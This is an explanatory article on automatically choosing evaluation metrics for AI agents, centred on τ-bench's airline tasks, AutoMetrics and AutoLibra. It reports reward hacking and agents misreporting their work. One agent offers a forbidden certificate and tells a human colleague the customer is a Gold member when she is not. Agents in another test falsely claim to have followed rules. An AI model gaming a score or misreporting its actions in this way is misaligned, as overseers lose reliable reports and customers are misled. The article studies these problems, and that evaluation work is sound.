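# Automatically choosing evaluation metrics for domain-specific AI agents

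## What choosing a metric for an AI agent involves

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, usually by calling tools such as a booking system or a search engine. Its trajectory is the record of everything it saw, did and answered during one task. A metric is any procedure that turns an output or a trajectory into a score. Developers use metrics to compare versions of an agent, to decide whether one is fit to release, and to improve the agent, since software can rewrite its instructions or retrain it to raise the score. Ratings from users or experts would be the best guide, but *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that they are usually scarce for prototypes and arrive too slowly to guide this kind of improvement. Developers therefore use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality that people want, which needs to suit the agent's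 particular job.

An airline's support agent is a useful example because it both talks to customers and takes actions that cost money. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used simulation of one. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can search and change a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A written policy sets out what the agent may do. Customers can cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it, or whenever the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business passengers can still cancel, but economy passengers need travel insurance and a reason that it covers. A regular member flying economy without insurance gets no compensation for a delay, however long it is. The agent has to apply much of this policy itself, because some of the booking tools carry out any well-formed request, including one that the policy forbids (*Reason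 Less, Verify More*, 2026).

Air Canada's website chatbot made a mistake of this kind in November 2022. It told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling if they did so within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy ruled out applications after travel. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

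### What the obvious metrics miss

A fluency score would not have caught the chatbot's error, since the answer was clear, polite and specific. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models on the τ-bench airline tasks. All three scored a perfect 1.00 for tone, so the tone score did not distinguish them. When a task counted as solved only if the agent also met six further requirements, such as obeying the policy and describing it correctly, GPT-5's success rate fell from 0.60 to 0.44 and Mistral-Large-3's from 0.40 to 0.09. Fluent prose can also hide a failure. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of whether agents obey a long rulebook, nearly every failed run ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the rules, often citing the sections it had broken.

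Metrics that measure similarity to a reference text can give a wrong answer a high score. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts how many short word sequences an output shares with the reference. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so synonyms also count. "You can claim the fare after travelling" and "you cannot claim the fare after travelling" share nearly every word but have opposite meanings, and giving a customer the wrong one could lead to a lawsuit against the airline. A correct refusal worded differently may score lower than either. A support conversation can also acceptably go many ways, so there is no single text to compare it with.

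Task success looks much safer, but it can still miss failures. In τ-bench, a program compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent's replies contain required strings, such as a price. The score is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. This is a verifiable reward, meaning a score that a program can compute exactly. Yao and colleagues warned from the start that a score of 1 might not be sufficient, because an agent could, for example, process a return without asking the customer to confirm it. Promises are a bigger gap, because a promise changes nothing in the database. The check on replies helps little, since it looks for required facts, not false ones, and *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that the main reward omits communication checks in most tasks.

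Cao and colleagues describe a case similar to the forbidden refund. A simulated customer with a regular membership claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 offered her a $50 certificate "as a Gold member" before looking her up. It then retrieved her profile, which listed her as regular, and passed her to a human colleague with a note describing her as a Gold member. The agent received full marks because the task required only that it look up the profile and leave the database unchanged.

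Estimates of how common such cases are depend on which lapses each study counts. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) counted only booking changes that the agent made without looking up the facts the policy told it to check. It found correct outcomes reached this way in 8–17% of the airline runs that changed the database. Cao and colleagues checked their six requirements and found violations in 27–78% of successes across the airline and retail tasks. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) counted breaches of every procedural rule, including the rule to use the calculator tool for sums, and found at least one in 48 of 58 perfect-score runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may break fewer rules, but that can't be determined from the reward alone.

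The check can also be wrong in the other direction. In another case from Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 refused every forbidden request from a customer with a family emergency, then offered her a new booking, which the policy allowed. She accepted, but the simulation ended before GPT-5 could make it. GPT-5 got full marks because the database was unchanged, and would have scored zero if it had completed the sale. *J-tau* (2026) reports that even after revisions, the benchmark still contains tasks that no agent can solve or that have no single right outcome.

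### What to measure, how to score it, and how to weigh the scores

These failures have different sources, because anyone who builds a metric makes three separate choices.

*What to measure* is a choice of criteria, each a stated requirement that an output can meet or fail, such as "the agent offers compensation only to customers who are entitled to it". Cao and colleagues derived four of their six criteria by asking which parts of a trajectory should agree with each other or with the policy: the agent's actions with the policy, its statements about the policy with the policy's text, its claims about what it has done with its actual tool calls, and the data it reports with the data the tools returned. The other two concern whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Success can also be measured in more than one way. GPT-5 solved 60% of airline attempts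 but only 44% of the tasks on all four attempts, and an airline with thousands of callers may care more about the lower number.

*How to score* a criterion depends on whether a program can check it. Programs suit exact requirements, such as a limit of three sentences. Confident AI, which makes the DeepEval evaluation library, warns in its documentation that a language model asked to enforce such a limit will sometimes give erratic scores, and counting sentences takes only a few lines of code. A program can also check the steps of a trajectory as well as its end. Rabinovich and colleagues had language models turn the airline's policy into code, then write code to search each trajectory for the lookups that the policy required. Such code can still be wrong. On about 400 runs that one of the researchers had labelled by hand, search code from Claude Sonnet 4 found exactly the right cases. Search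 code from GPT-5.1-Codex also found them all, but more than half of the cases it flagged were false alarms.

Many criteria are hard to check with code. Whether an agent has misdescribed a refund rule, for example, depends on meaning. For such criteria, developers use a judge, which is a language model that scores outputs, usually against a rubric (a list of criteria, often weighted). *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses a rubric for trajectories with six categories of bad behaviour, each split into six to nine items that the judge scores from 0 to 4. The judge in Cao and colleagues' experiment was GPT-5, which read the policy, the expected answer and the whole transcript. When the researchers examined all 131 airline successes that it had flagged, they agreed with 94–95% of its verdicts. That is a good result, but reviewing flagged conversations cannot show how many violations the judge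 missed.

*How to weigh* the scores together can decide which agent wins. Suppose an agent meets six requirements out of seven. An average gives it 0.86. Cao and colleagues multiply instead, so that a single failure brings the total to zero:

U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × … × I₆

Here U is task success, and each I is 1 if the agent met that requirement and 0 if it did not. On τ-bench's retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking by 0.68 to 0.61 on task success, but loses by 0.16 to 0.27 after the multiplication. The researchers acknowledge a drawback of multiplying, which is that a minor violation counts as much as a serious one. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) describes a retail conversation that a more recent judge, GPT-6 Sol, marked as a failure because the agent had sent messages and called tools in the same turn, which the policy prohibits. The agent had made all three requested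 changes correctly. The business has to decide whether that violation deserves the same zero as an unauthorised refund.

### Measuring agreement with people: Kendall's tau

To find out whether a metric is any good, researchers compare its scores with human ratings of the same outputs. A common measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which looks only at order. It takes every possible pair of outputs and counts the pairs that the metric and the person put in the same order (C) and those they put in opposite orders (D). Without ties,

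tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

The result runs from −1 (one ranking is the reverse of the other) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical).

Suppose a supervisor at the airline ranks four conversations A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the metric ranks them A, C, B, D. Four conversations make six pairs. Five pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one (B and C) is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau)/2, which here is 83%. A tau of 0.38 means 69%, and a tau of 0 means 50%, the same as chance. The conversion is only approximate when ratings contain ties, and real ratings contain many, especially when people give only a thumbs up or down.

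Tau weights all pairs equally. If B was a correct refusal and C was a warm message promising a forbidden refund, the metric's only error was on the pair the airline cared about most, but its tau is still 0.67.

### Choosing from a fixed stock

The simplest automatic method needs no ratings. DeepEval uses a fixed decision tree of questions to recommend ready-made metrics. Two of the questions, as quoted by Ryan and colleagues, are whether the application uses retrieval-augmented generation (looking up documents before answering) and whether safety is a priority. The ready-made metrics for agents listed in Databricks' *deep eval* documentation include task completion, choice of the right tools, correctness of the inputs passed to those tools, and efficiency of the agent's steps. DeepEval advises using no more than five metrics, including two or three generic ones for the type of system.

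This takes minutes and gives a developer a starting point, but a tree written in advance for every kind of application cannot include questions about one airline's refund rules. hamel.dev's *Should I use "ready-to-use" evaluation metrics?* goes further, arguing that good scores on generic qualities such as helpfulness do not show that a system works. It recommends reading through real failures, turning each recurring one into a yes-or-no check, and testing those checks against human judgement. For the airline, one check could be whether the agent promised compensation that the policy forbids.

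*MetaMetrics* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2024) uses human ratings to choose among existing metrics. It runs every metric in a pool on outputs that people have rated, rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, and looks for the combination that agrees best with the ratings. One version uses a weighted sum and searches for the weights by Bayesian optimisation. It tries a set of weights, computes tau against the human ratings, fits a statistical model that predicts tau for untried weights, then tries the most promising of those and repeats. The other version uses XGBoost, which fits a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. This version can also drop the least useful metric after each round.

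On news summaries, BLEU and BERTScore each reached a tau of about 0.13 with human ratings, and the best mixture of conventional metrics reached 0.21. Adding language-model judges to the pool raised the best mixture to 0.447, but one of those judges, G-Eval running on GPT-4, reached 0.422 alone. So most of the improvement came from having a good metric available, and little came from the weighting.

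A regression can only weigh the metrics in its pool, which becomes a serious problem on an unusual task. Ryan and colleagues fitted the MetaMetrics pool to two tasks that none of its metrics were designed for. Tau was −0.21 for product descriptions and −0.12 for travel plans, so the combined score tended to rank outputs slightly backwards. Because of this limit, their own system, AutoMetrics, also writes new criteria for each task.

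### Optimising an agent against the metric

Once a metric exists, developers can use it to improve the agent automatically. The cheaper way is to rewrite the prompt, the written instructions the agent receives before each conversation. The agent works through a set of practice tasks, and the metric scores the results. Another language model reads the trajectories and scores, along with any reasons the judge gave, and proposes a revised prompt, perhaps with a new line telling the agent to check the booking date before cancelling. If the revision scores higher on separate tasks, it replaces the old prompt and the cycle repeats. This doesn't change the model itself, but instructions can matter a great deal. When Yao and colleagues removed the airline policy from GPT-4o's prompt, its success rate fell from 33% to 11%.

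Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The agent attempts the same task several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ, and each attempt receives a score, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the choices in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely. Over many tasks, this can build habits that are not described in any prompt. *MUA-RL* (2025) and *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) both apply the method to tool-using agents and test them on airline support. In its basic form, the algorithm receives only the score, so it reinforces whatever preceded a high one, including choices unrelated to good service.

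Goodhart's law describes the danger. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. The usual wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Researchers calculate a metric's tau on outputs that the agent produces today, but optimisation moves the agent towards higher-scoring outputs, which may be of a kind that nobody has rated. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy score rises while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. The agent need not intend this, and researchers have measured it in models trained against rubrics.

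One of the two gaps that reward hacking can exploit is that the judge may misapply the criteria. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested a judge that approves or blocks an airline agent's changes before they go through. In one case, the agent stated that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 fare difference, and the judge accepted the claim. The booking system then refused the payment because the card held too little. With another agent, the judge blocked a valid change because it did not accept "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" as explicit consent. Training against such a judge could teach an agent to make convenient claims and to coax customers into saying exactly "yes".

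The other gap is that the criteria may omit part of what people want. An agent trained on τ-bench's database check alone loses no reward by promising certificates to angry customers, and it would earn more if those promises ended conversations before it made a forbidden change. A more accurate judge would not fix this, because the problem is in the criteria rather than in how the judge applies them.

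## How AutoMetrics selects and weights metrics from under 100 ratings

AutoMetrics starts from a short description of the task and a set of outputs that people have rated. The ratings can be as simple as a thumbs up or down, with no reasons given. Ryan and colleagues at Stanford University and American Express built it to turn these ratings into about five metrics, each with a weight, so that the weighted sum predicts how people would rate a new output. For example, an airline supervisor could mark 80 past conversations as good or bad, and the software would look for criteria that explain her marks.

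AutoMetrics generates new metrics for the task, retrieves existing ones from a library, uses regression to select and weight them, and writes a report on the result.

### Generating and retrieving candidates

AutoMetrics generates 17 new metrics by default. For 15 of them, a language model reads some outputs with high ratings and some with low ones, then lists how they differ. Ten of these differences become single-criterion metrics, in which a judge receives a one-sentence description of the quality and scores each output on it. Another five become rubrics, in which the model also describes what earns each score from 1 to 5. The remaining two metrics are judges with no named criterion. One sees rated outputs as examples, and the software tries five random sets of examples and keeps the set that brings the judge's scores closest to the human ones. For the other, an optimiser named MIPROv2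 rewrites the judge's instructions and chooses examples.

Ryan and colleagues chose this mix after comparing eight methods on about 30 sets of ratings. With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, the judge that saw examples did best, with an average tau of 0.323. The judge with rewritten instructions averaged 0.287, the single-criterion judges 0.281, and a small model fine-tuned directly on the ratings 0.108. Metrics written as code averaged 0.159, but they beat the single-criterion judges at predicting how verbose people found a chatbot's answers (0.290 against 0.193 on one dataset), presumably because code can count words.

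The library, MetricBank, holds 48 metrics from the research literature, including BLEU and BERTScore. It also has a few reward models, which are models already trained on human preferences to score responses. Of the 48 metrics, 29 need a reference text, which leaves 19 for a task without one, such as airline support. Each metric has a card that describes what it measures, what inputs it needs, which tasks it suits and how it is known to fail. The software writes cards for the generated metrics too.

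Running every metric would take a lot of computing power, since the largest reward model alone needs about 130 GB of graphics memory. The software therefore searches the cards using the task description as the query. ColBERT, a text-search model, finds the closest cards, and a language model then ranks those and keeps the top 30. When Qwen3-32B did the ranking, its top ten included only about half of the metrics that agreed best with people's ratings, which is a reason to keep as many as 30.

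If the developer supplies fewer than 80 ratings, AutoMetrics by default ignores the 48 metrics in MetricBank and uses only the 17 it has just generated. The retrieval step keeps up to 30 metrics, so it removes none of these.

### Weighting the candidates by regression

Each remaining metric scores every rated output. The software converts the scores to z-scores by subtracting the metric's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a metric running from 1 to 5 counts the same as one running from 0 to 1. It then fits a partial least squares (PLS) regression, which chooses the weights

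w* = arg max cov(Xw, y)², with ‖w‖ = 1

X is the table of scores, with a row for each output and a column for each metric. The ratings are y and the weights are w, so Xw is the weighted sum for each output. The formula picks the weights whose weighted sum moves most strongly with the ratings. The condition on the right, that the squared weights add up to 1, stops the answer from growing without limit. A final step rescales the weighted sum t = Xw* to the units of the ratings:

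ŷ = βt, where β = (t · y) / (t · t)

In the solution, each metric's weight is proportional to its own covariance with the ratings. Suppose the supervisor has rated six conversations, with 1 for good and −1 for bad, and there are three metrics. A agrees with her every time, B agrees on four of the six, and C is the exact opposite of B. For each metric, the last column gives the sum of score times rating over the six conversations.

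| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |
| Metric A | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 6 |
| Metric B | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Metric C | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Dividing the sums by √(6² + 2² + 2²), or 6.63, gives weights of about 0.90, 0.30 and −0.30. Conversations 1 and 2 then get a combined score of 1.51, conversation 3 gets 0.30, and the other three get the negatives of these scores. Here β is 0.72, so the predicted ratings are 1.08 for conversations 1 and 2 and 0.22 for conversation 3. Multiplying every score by the same positive β doesn't change the order of the conversations or the tau.

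The supervisor liked conversation 3 as much as the first two, but its score is only a fifth of theirs. B lowers its score, and C, which contains the same information as B, lowers it again. Ordinary least squares would have avoided this by giving all the weight to A. But when there are more metrics than ratings, ordinary least squares can usually fit the ratings perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of them useless for new outputs. PLS gives one stable answer, but it counts duplicates twice. This happened in a published example for travel plans, where two of the five metrics, "Cultural and Local Integration" and "Cultural and Local Experiences", together held 43% of the weight.

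After fitting a regression on all the candidate metrics, the software keeps the five with the largest absolute weights and fits the regression again on those five. It then drops any generated metric with a negative weight, so fewer than five may remain.

The software removes C if it is a generated judge but keeps it if it is an existing measure, such as length. A language model writes each generated judge to describe something good, such as "explains the policy thoroughly". A negative weight on that judge would mean that the supervisor prefers agents that explain the policy badly, but with so few ratings, coincidence is a more likely explanation. An existing measure could reasonably have either sign. For example, a supervisor may well prefer short conversations, which would give length a negative weight. If C is removed, conversation 3 gets half the score of the first two instead of a fifth.

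The rule for existing metrics can cause a problem once developers start optimising for the combined score. In an example on sentence simplification, AutoMetrics kept ParaScoreFree, a measure of paraphrase quality that rewards text for keeping the original meaning while changing the words, with a weight of −1.61. A model could therefore raise the combined score by changing the sentence's meaning or by copying it almost unchanged, neither of which simplifies it. The other four metrics might prevent this.

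The report lists each chosen metric with its weight and its agreement with the ratings. The judges also output their reasoning, so a developer can read why a conversation scored badly.

### Coincidences when ratings are few

In the six-conversation example, metric A looks ideal, but a useless metric could easily have produced the same scores. There are 20 ways to mark three conversations out of six as good, and one of them matches the supervisor exactly. A metric that picks three at random therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of a perfect match. With 30 such metrics, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is

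1 − (19/20)³⁰ ≈ 0.79

An existing metric can keep a negative weight, so a perfectly reversed match would fit the regression equally well. Including reversed matches raises the chance to 96%.

With more ratings, perfect matches by chance become practically impossible, but weaker ones still occur. For 30 unrelated metrics and no ties, the highest tau that occurs by chance averages about 0.23 with 37 ratings and 0.16 with 80. Many of the taus that Ryan and colleagues report are of a similar size. Chance matches don't carry over to new outputs, so only a test on outputs that the regression has not seen can show whether a metric is good or just matched the ratings by chance.

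In experiments on separate development data, the generated metrics alone reached a tau of 0.433 with 37 training ratings for travel plans. Adding MetricBank lowered it to 0.329, probably because the regression picked some existing metrics that had matched the ratings by chance. On a much larger set of chatbot responses, adding MetricBank raised tau from 0.308 to 0.387. AutoMetrics therefore ignores MetricBank by default when there are fewer than 80 ratings.

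Generated metrics can pick up incidental details too, because the language model writes them after reading only a few examples. The rubric for travel plans was meant for any destination, but its description of a top score mentions snow monkeys, winter illuminations in Sapporo and eating KFC at Christmas, a Japanese custom. Some sample plans were evidently for Japan. A judge can probably ignore those details when it scores a plan for Hawaii, but they add nothing and may mislead it.

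AutoMetrics prints a warning when a metric's agreement with the ratings has a p-value above 0.05. This is weak protection if the software calculates the p-value on the same ratings it used to choose the metric. A useless metric has a 1 in 20 chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of 30 useless metrics passes is 79%. Ryan and colleagues say that domain experts still need to remove spurious metrics that the automatic filter misses.

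A person should also check for metrics that reflect what the raters preferred but reward something undesirable. One of the five metrics chosen for product descriptions was "Avoidance of Weaknesses", which rewards text that leaves out drawbacks, such as the fact that a cream may clog pores. The raters may have preferred such descriptions, but a customer with sensitive skin would not. Similarly, if supervisors at an airline preferred conversations in which the agent never mentioned a fee, AutoMetrics could produce a metric that rewards leaving it out.

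### How well the metrics match human ratings

Ryan and colleagues tested the system on five tasks. MetricBank has suitable metrics for two of them, which use 360 simplified sentences and about 20,000 chatbot responses. The other three have no purpose-built metric and use 100 product descriptions from EvalGen (an earlier study of how people grade AI outputs), 5,204 code suggestions that programmers accepted or rejected, and 72 travel plans. The table gives the system's Kendall's tau on test data, with 95% intervals over five runs, next to that of the best competing method.

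| Task | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | Best alternative | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.316 ± 0.02 | 0.294 ± 0.04 (single judge) | 0.321 ± 0.04 | 0.272 ± 0.02 (single judge) |
| Chatbot responses | 0.342 ± 0.01 | 0.334 ± 0.02 (single judge) | 0.324 ± 0.01 | 0.327 ± 0.00 (existing metric) |
| Product descriptions | 0.382 ± 0.05 | 0.272 ± 0.13 (single judge) | 0.334 ± 0.06 | 0.193 ± 0.00 (existing metric) |
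| Code suggestions | 0.145 ± 0.00 | 0.138 ± 0.00 (existing metric) | 0.160 ± 0.00 | 0.152 ± 0.01 (DnA-Eval) |
| Travel plans | 0.365 ± 0.08 | 0.353 ± 0.25 (DnA-Eval) | −0.034 ± 0.17 | 0.223 ± 0.20 (fine-tuned model) |

The single judge is a language model that scores each output using the human raters' instructions. DnA-Eval has a language model choose three criteria and their weights without using any ratings. The existing metric is the MetricBank metric that did best on validation data.

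With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics has the highest tau on all five tasks, but most of the leads are small. Its interval overlaps that of the best alternative on every task except code suggestions, where the lead is 0.007. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, and leading on all five tasks is some evidence of one. With GPT-4o-mini, AutoMetrics leads on three tasks and practically ties on chatbot responses. On travel plans, its tau is −0.034, no better than chance, while a single judge that used no ratings reached 0.199 ± 0.13.

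The intervals also leave out the error that comes from which outputs happened to be in the test set, because they only measure how much the result varied from run to run. The best existing metric scored 0.074 ± 0.00 on travel plans, and its interval is zero because a fixed metric gives the same result on the same data every time. The true uncertainty is much larger, since at most 35 plans were left for development and testing together after 37 were used for training.

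The paper's headline claim is that AutoMetrics improves on a single judge by up to 33.4%, and American Express' *When Human Feedback Is Scarce, How Do You Evaluate AI?* (2026) repeats the figure. Ryan and colleagues say the figure comes from the product descriptions, but the taus in their table rise from 0.272 to 0.382, an improvement of 40%. The taus are more informative than either percentage because they mean that the share of pairs in the right order rose from roughly 64% to 69%.

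The single judge was also a weak baseline on that task. Its entire instruction was to rate the response as good (1) or bad (0), with no criteria or examples, whereas AutoMetrics had learned from 57 ratings. Having only two possible scores also produces many ties, which makes outputs harder to rank. A developer who spent an hour writing proper criteria might close much of the gap.

Most of the benefit seems to come from generating good judges, and less from the metric bank or the regression. Across the 25 main runs with Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics had generated 103 of the 125 metrics it selected, and nearly all the others were reward models. On development data, using only the single best metric gave a tau of 0.393 for chatbot responses and 0.356 for travel plans, slightly higher than the five-metric combinations (0.387 and 0.329). For product descriptions, however, the combination raised tau from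 0.353 ± 0.23 to 0.474 ± 0.03. The much narrower interval suggests that using five metrics mainly reduces the risk of relying on one bad one.

The full metric cards also help. Replacing them with one-sentence descriptions in the search lowered tau on all five tasks, most on product descriptions (from 0.522 to 0.427 with 20 metrics retrieved).

To find out how many ratings a developer needs, Ryan and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 160 for simplified sentences and from 5 to 640 for chatbot responses and code suggestions. On all three, performance levelled off at about 80 ratings, and with fewer ratings, results varied a lot from run to run. Adding more than 80 ratings helps this method little, but the metrics can still be inaccurate at that point. For code suggestions, the final tau was about 0.15, which corresponds to ordering 57% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

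### Sensitivity and stability

Agreement with past ratings doesn't show how a metric will react to a change in quality, so Ryan and colleagues also tested this directly. A language model rewrote outputs to make them worse in some specified way. It also produced versions that should be equally good, by rephrasing or reordering the text. The researchers then calculated two numbers from scores scaled between 0 and 1:

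Sensitivity = share of outputs whose worse version scores lower than the original

Stability = 1 − average size of the score change between an original and its equally good version

Both are necessary. A metric that gives everything 0.5 has perfect stability and zero sensitivity.

On simplified sentences, chatbot responses and travel plans, AutoMetrics gave the worse version a lower score in 81.0–97.8% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 50% for random scores. Its stability was also higher than the random baseline on every task. To check the rewrites, a colleague from outside the project rated 150 simplified sentences by hand. Those ratings had a sensitivity of 0.83 and a stability of 0.80, so the damage was usually but not always visible to a person.

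These results are encouraging, but a language model prompted to damage a text tends to leave obvious signs that another language model may be especially good at detecting. The tests also didn't include conversations with tool calls. They can't show whether the metrics would detect a single forbidden promise in a polite, otherwise excellent reply.

Ryan and colleagues also found that metrics built with one language model agree less well with human ratings when a different model runs them. A developer who wants to switch to a better model as the judge should therefore repeat the whole process, but can reuse the old ratings.

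### The airline experiment

A metric that predicts ratings might still be a poor target for optimisation. Ryan and colleagues tested this on the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, using half for training and half for testing. Their agent, which alternated between reasoning and tool calls, attempted each training task eight times at slightly different levels of randomness. This produced 200 trajectories, and τ-bench's program marked each one as a success or a failure.

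AutoMetrics then generated 30 candidate metrics, selected five, and dropped two of those because their weights were negative. The remaining three were a rubric for applying membership benefits correctly, a rubric for passing customers to a human colleague when appropriate, and a single criterion for obeying the airline's policy. Their combined score had a tau of 0.247 with τ-bench's verdicts, which means it put about 62% of pairs in the right order.

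GEPA, which improves prompts in the way the previous section described, then rewrote the agent's instructions. It tried to raise the agent's score on the three metrics in one version of the experiment, and on τ-bench's verifiable reward in another. Before optimisation, the agent solved 60% of the test tasks. After 2,000 practice attempts, it solved 72% (± 6 points) with AutoMetrics and 68% (± 11 points) with the verifiable reward, both over five trials. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AutoMetrics can match or exceed a verifiable reward. American Express describes the agents that used the verifiable reward as "trained", but neither run changed the model's weights.

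On 25 tasks, these percentages correspond to an average of 15 solved before optimisation, 18 with AutoMetrics and 17 with the verifiable reward, so the two optimised agents differ by one task. If the ± figures are 95% intervals, as elsewhere in the paper, AutoMetrics could be from about 9 percentage points worse to 17 better. Matching the verifiable reward is also a low bar, because its own interval runs from 57% to 79% and includes the 60% baseline, so it's not clear that optimising with it helped at all.

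The improvement over the baseline has better support, with a reported p-value below 0.05. But the five trials repeated the same 25 tasks, so they mainly show that the new prompt is better on those tasks. The strength of the evidence that it is better at airline support in general depends on how many different tasks had changed results. Suppose the new prompt fixed three tasks and broke none. If each result were equally likely to improve or worsen, all three would improve by chance one time in eight.

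Ryan and colleagues also fitted the metrics to τ-bench's verdicts rather than to human ratings. The verdicts come from an exact program, which is more consistent than a human rater, and there were 200 of them, twice the number of ratings in the paper's main claim. But they came from only 25 tasks, and the researchers warn that metrics built on so little variety begin to overfit the data. The experiment shows that three judges can approximate a verifiable reward well enough to guide a prompt optimiser, but it leaves open whether metrics fitted to real supervisors' ratings would do the same.

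It is still promising that the optimiser made at least as much progress with the generated metric as with the exact reward, despite the metric's low tau of 0.247. The judges' written reasons may explain this, because GEPA uses a language model that reads feedback, and "the agent offered a certificate to a regular member" is more useful to it than a score of zero. The membership rubric gives its lowest score to agents that offer certificates to regular members without insurance. τ-bench's database check can't detect such an offer, so in this respect the generated metric is better than the reward it was fitted to.

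### Faults in τ-bench's scoring

The experiment used τ-bench both to fit the metrics and to measure the result, so errors in τ-bench's scoring affect both steps. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested it with two useless agents. One did nothing and passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% they cite for an agent running on GPT-4o. The other output all the data in the database and passed 40%.

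The cause is the way the benchmark tests refusals. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket for a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket doesn't qualify and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and the task requires no particular words in the reply, so an agent that never responds gets full marks. Dumping all the data works on a few more tasks because their required text is short, such as "4", and appears somewhere in the dump.

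The program is accurate about what it does check. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) replayed a successful trajectory through the official scorer with one database change altered, and the score fell from 1 to 0. A wrong answer string had the same effect. But an empty trajectory passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks.

The original quality checks were unlikely to find this problem. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task at least 40 times and examined the ones the agent never solved. That method finds impossible tasks, but it would probably miss tasks that are too easy to pass.

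*J-tau*, which translated a revised version of the benchmark into Japanese, found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the simulated customer had several payment cards and no information about which to use, so the agent had to guess the right one to succeed. On the six airline tasks that the team repaired, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28% before the repairs and 78% on the repaired Japanese versions.

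The same team found a flaw in the revised benchmark's scoring. It treats runs in which the agent keeps returning empty or malformed replies as technical errors and excludes them. When the team counted these runs as failures, the airline score of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, fell from 93.3 to 28.7. It's not clear that this flaw affected the AutoMetrics experiment, which used its own agent program, but optimising against such a score could teach an agent to return empty replies on hard tasks.

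If the 25 test tasks in the AutoMetrics experiment resembled the full set, an agent would get credit for doing nothing on nine or ten of them, and two or three might have no fair answer. This makes an improvement of three tasks hard to interpret.

The faults may also have influenced the metrics. Transferring a customer to a human doesn't change the database, so an agent that does this usually passes tasks where the correct outcome is no change, whether or not it understood the policy. AutoMetrics fitted its weights to those results, and one of its three metrics rewards transfers. That metric's rubric gives the top score only to agents that transfer even when a customer's intention is just unclear, though most airlines would want the agent to ask a question. An agent optimised on this metric could transfer too many customers, and τ-bench would still give it full marks on the refusal tasks.

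## How AutoLibra turns written comments into metrics

A thumbs down shows that a supervisor disliked a conversation but not why, so AutoMetrics has to infer the reason by comparing good outputs with bad ones. A written comment usually states the reason. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that builds metrics from such comments. The method copies thematic analysis, in which social scientists label passages of interviews and then group the labels into themes.

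In Collaborative Gym (CoGym), people work with an agent on jobs such as planning a trip, and the researchers reused these users' comments on 197 trajectories. For the other tasks, five researchers read and commented on 100 trajectories from each of Sotopia, where agents role-play social situations, and WebArena and WebVoyager, where agents carry out tasks on websites. Each trajectory has one comment, which took less than five minutes to write. The annotators had to name specific good or bad behaviour and avoid general praise or criticism.

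### From a comment to a metric

In one WebVoyager task, an agent had to compare the prices and chips of the iPhone 14 Pro and iPhone 15 Pro. It opened the iPhone tab and clicked on the iPhone 16 Pro Max. The annotator commented that the agent hadn't used the drop-down menu to choose the 14 or 15.

AutoLibra first gives the trajectory and the comment to GPT-4o, which splits the comment into separate points and finds the behaviour that each point refers to. A point has three parts:

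(behaviour, feedback, sign)

Here the behaviour is selecting the iPhone 16 Pro Max, the feedback is that the agent didn't select either phone named in the task, and the sign is negative. Most comments contain one or two points. For example, an annotator wrote that an agent shopping for climbing gear had searched correctly but hadn't sorted the results by price. This comment contains a positive point about the search and a negative one about the agent clicking on product categories instead of the sorting menu.

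Another model, o3-mini, then sorts the points from all the trajectories into groups of similar behaviours. The iPhone point and the sorting point go into the same group, because both agents used the wrong control on the page. This group becomes a metric called "Element Interaction Accuracy", defined as whether the agent uses the correct links, buttons and text boxes. The metric also includes a list of good examples, such as using a site's filter to find audio datasets, and a list of bad ones. The praise for the climbing search goes into a different metric, about search strategy.

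Zhu and colleagues prompt o3-mini to group only very similar behaviours, but not to restrict a metric to one website or character. They had first tried k-means, a standard method for grouping data, but it mostly grouped points by task similarity.

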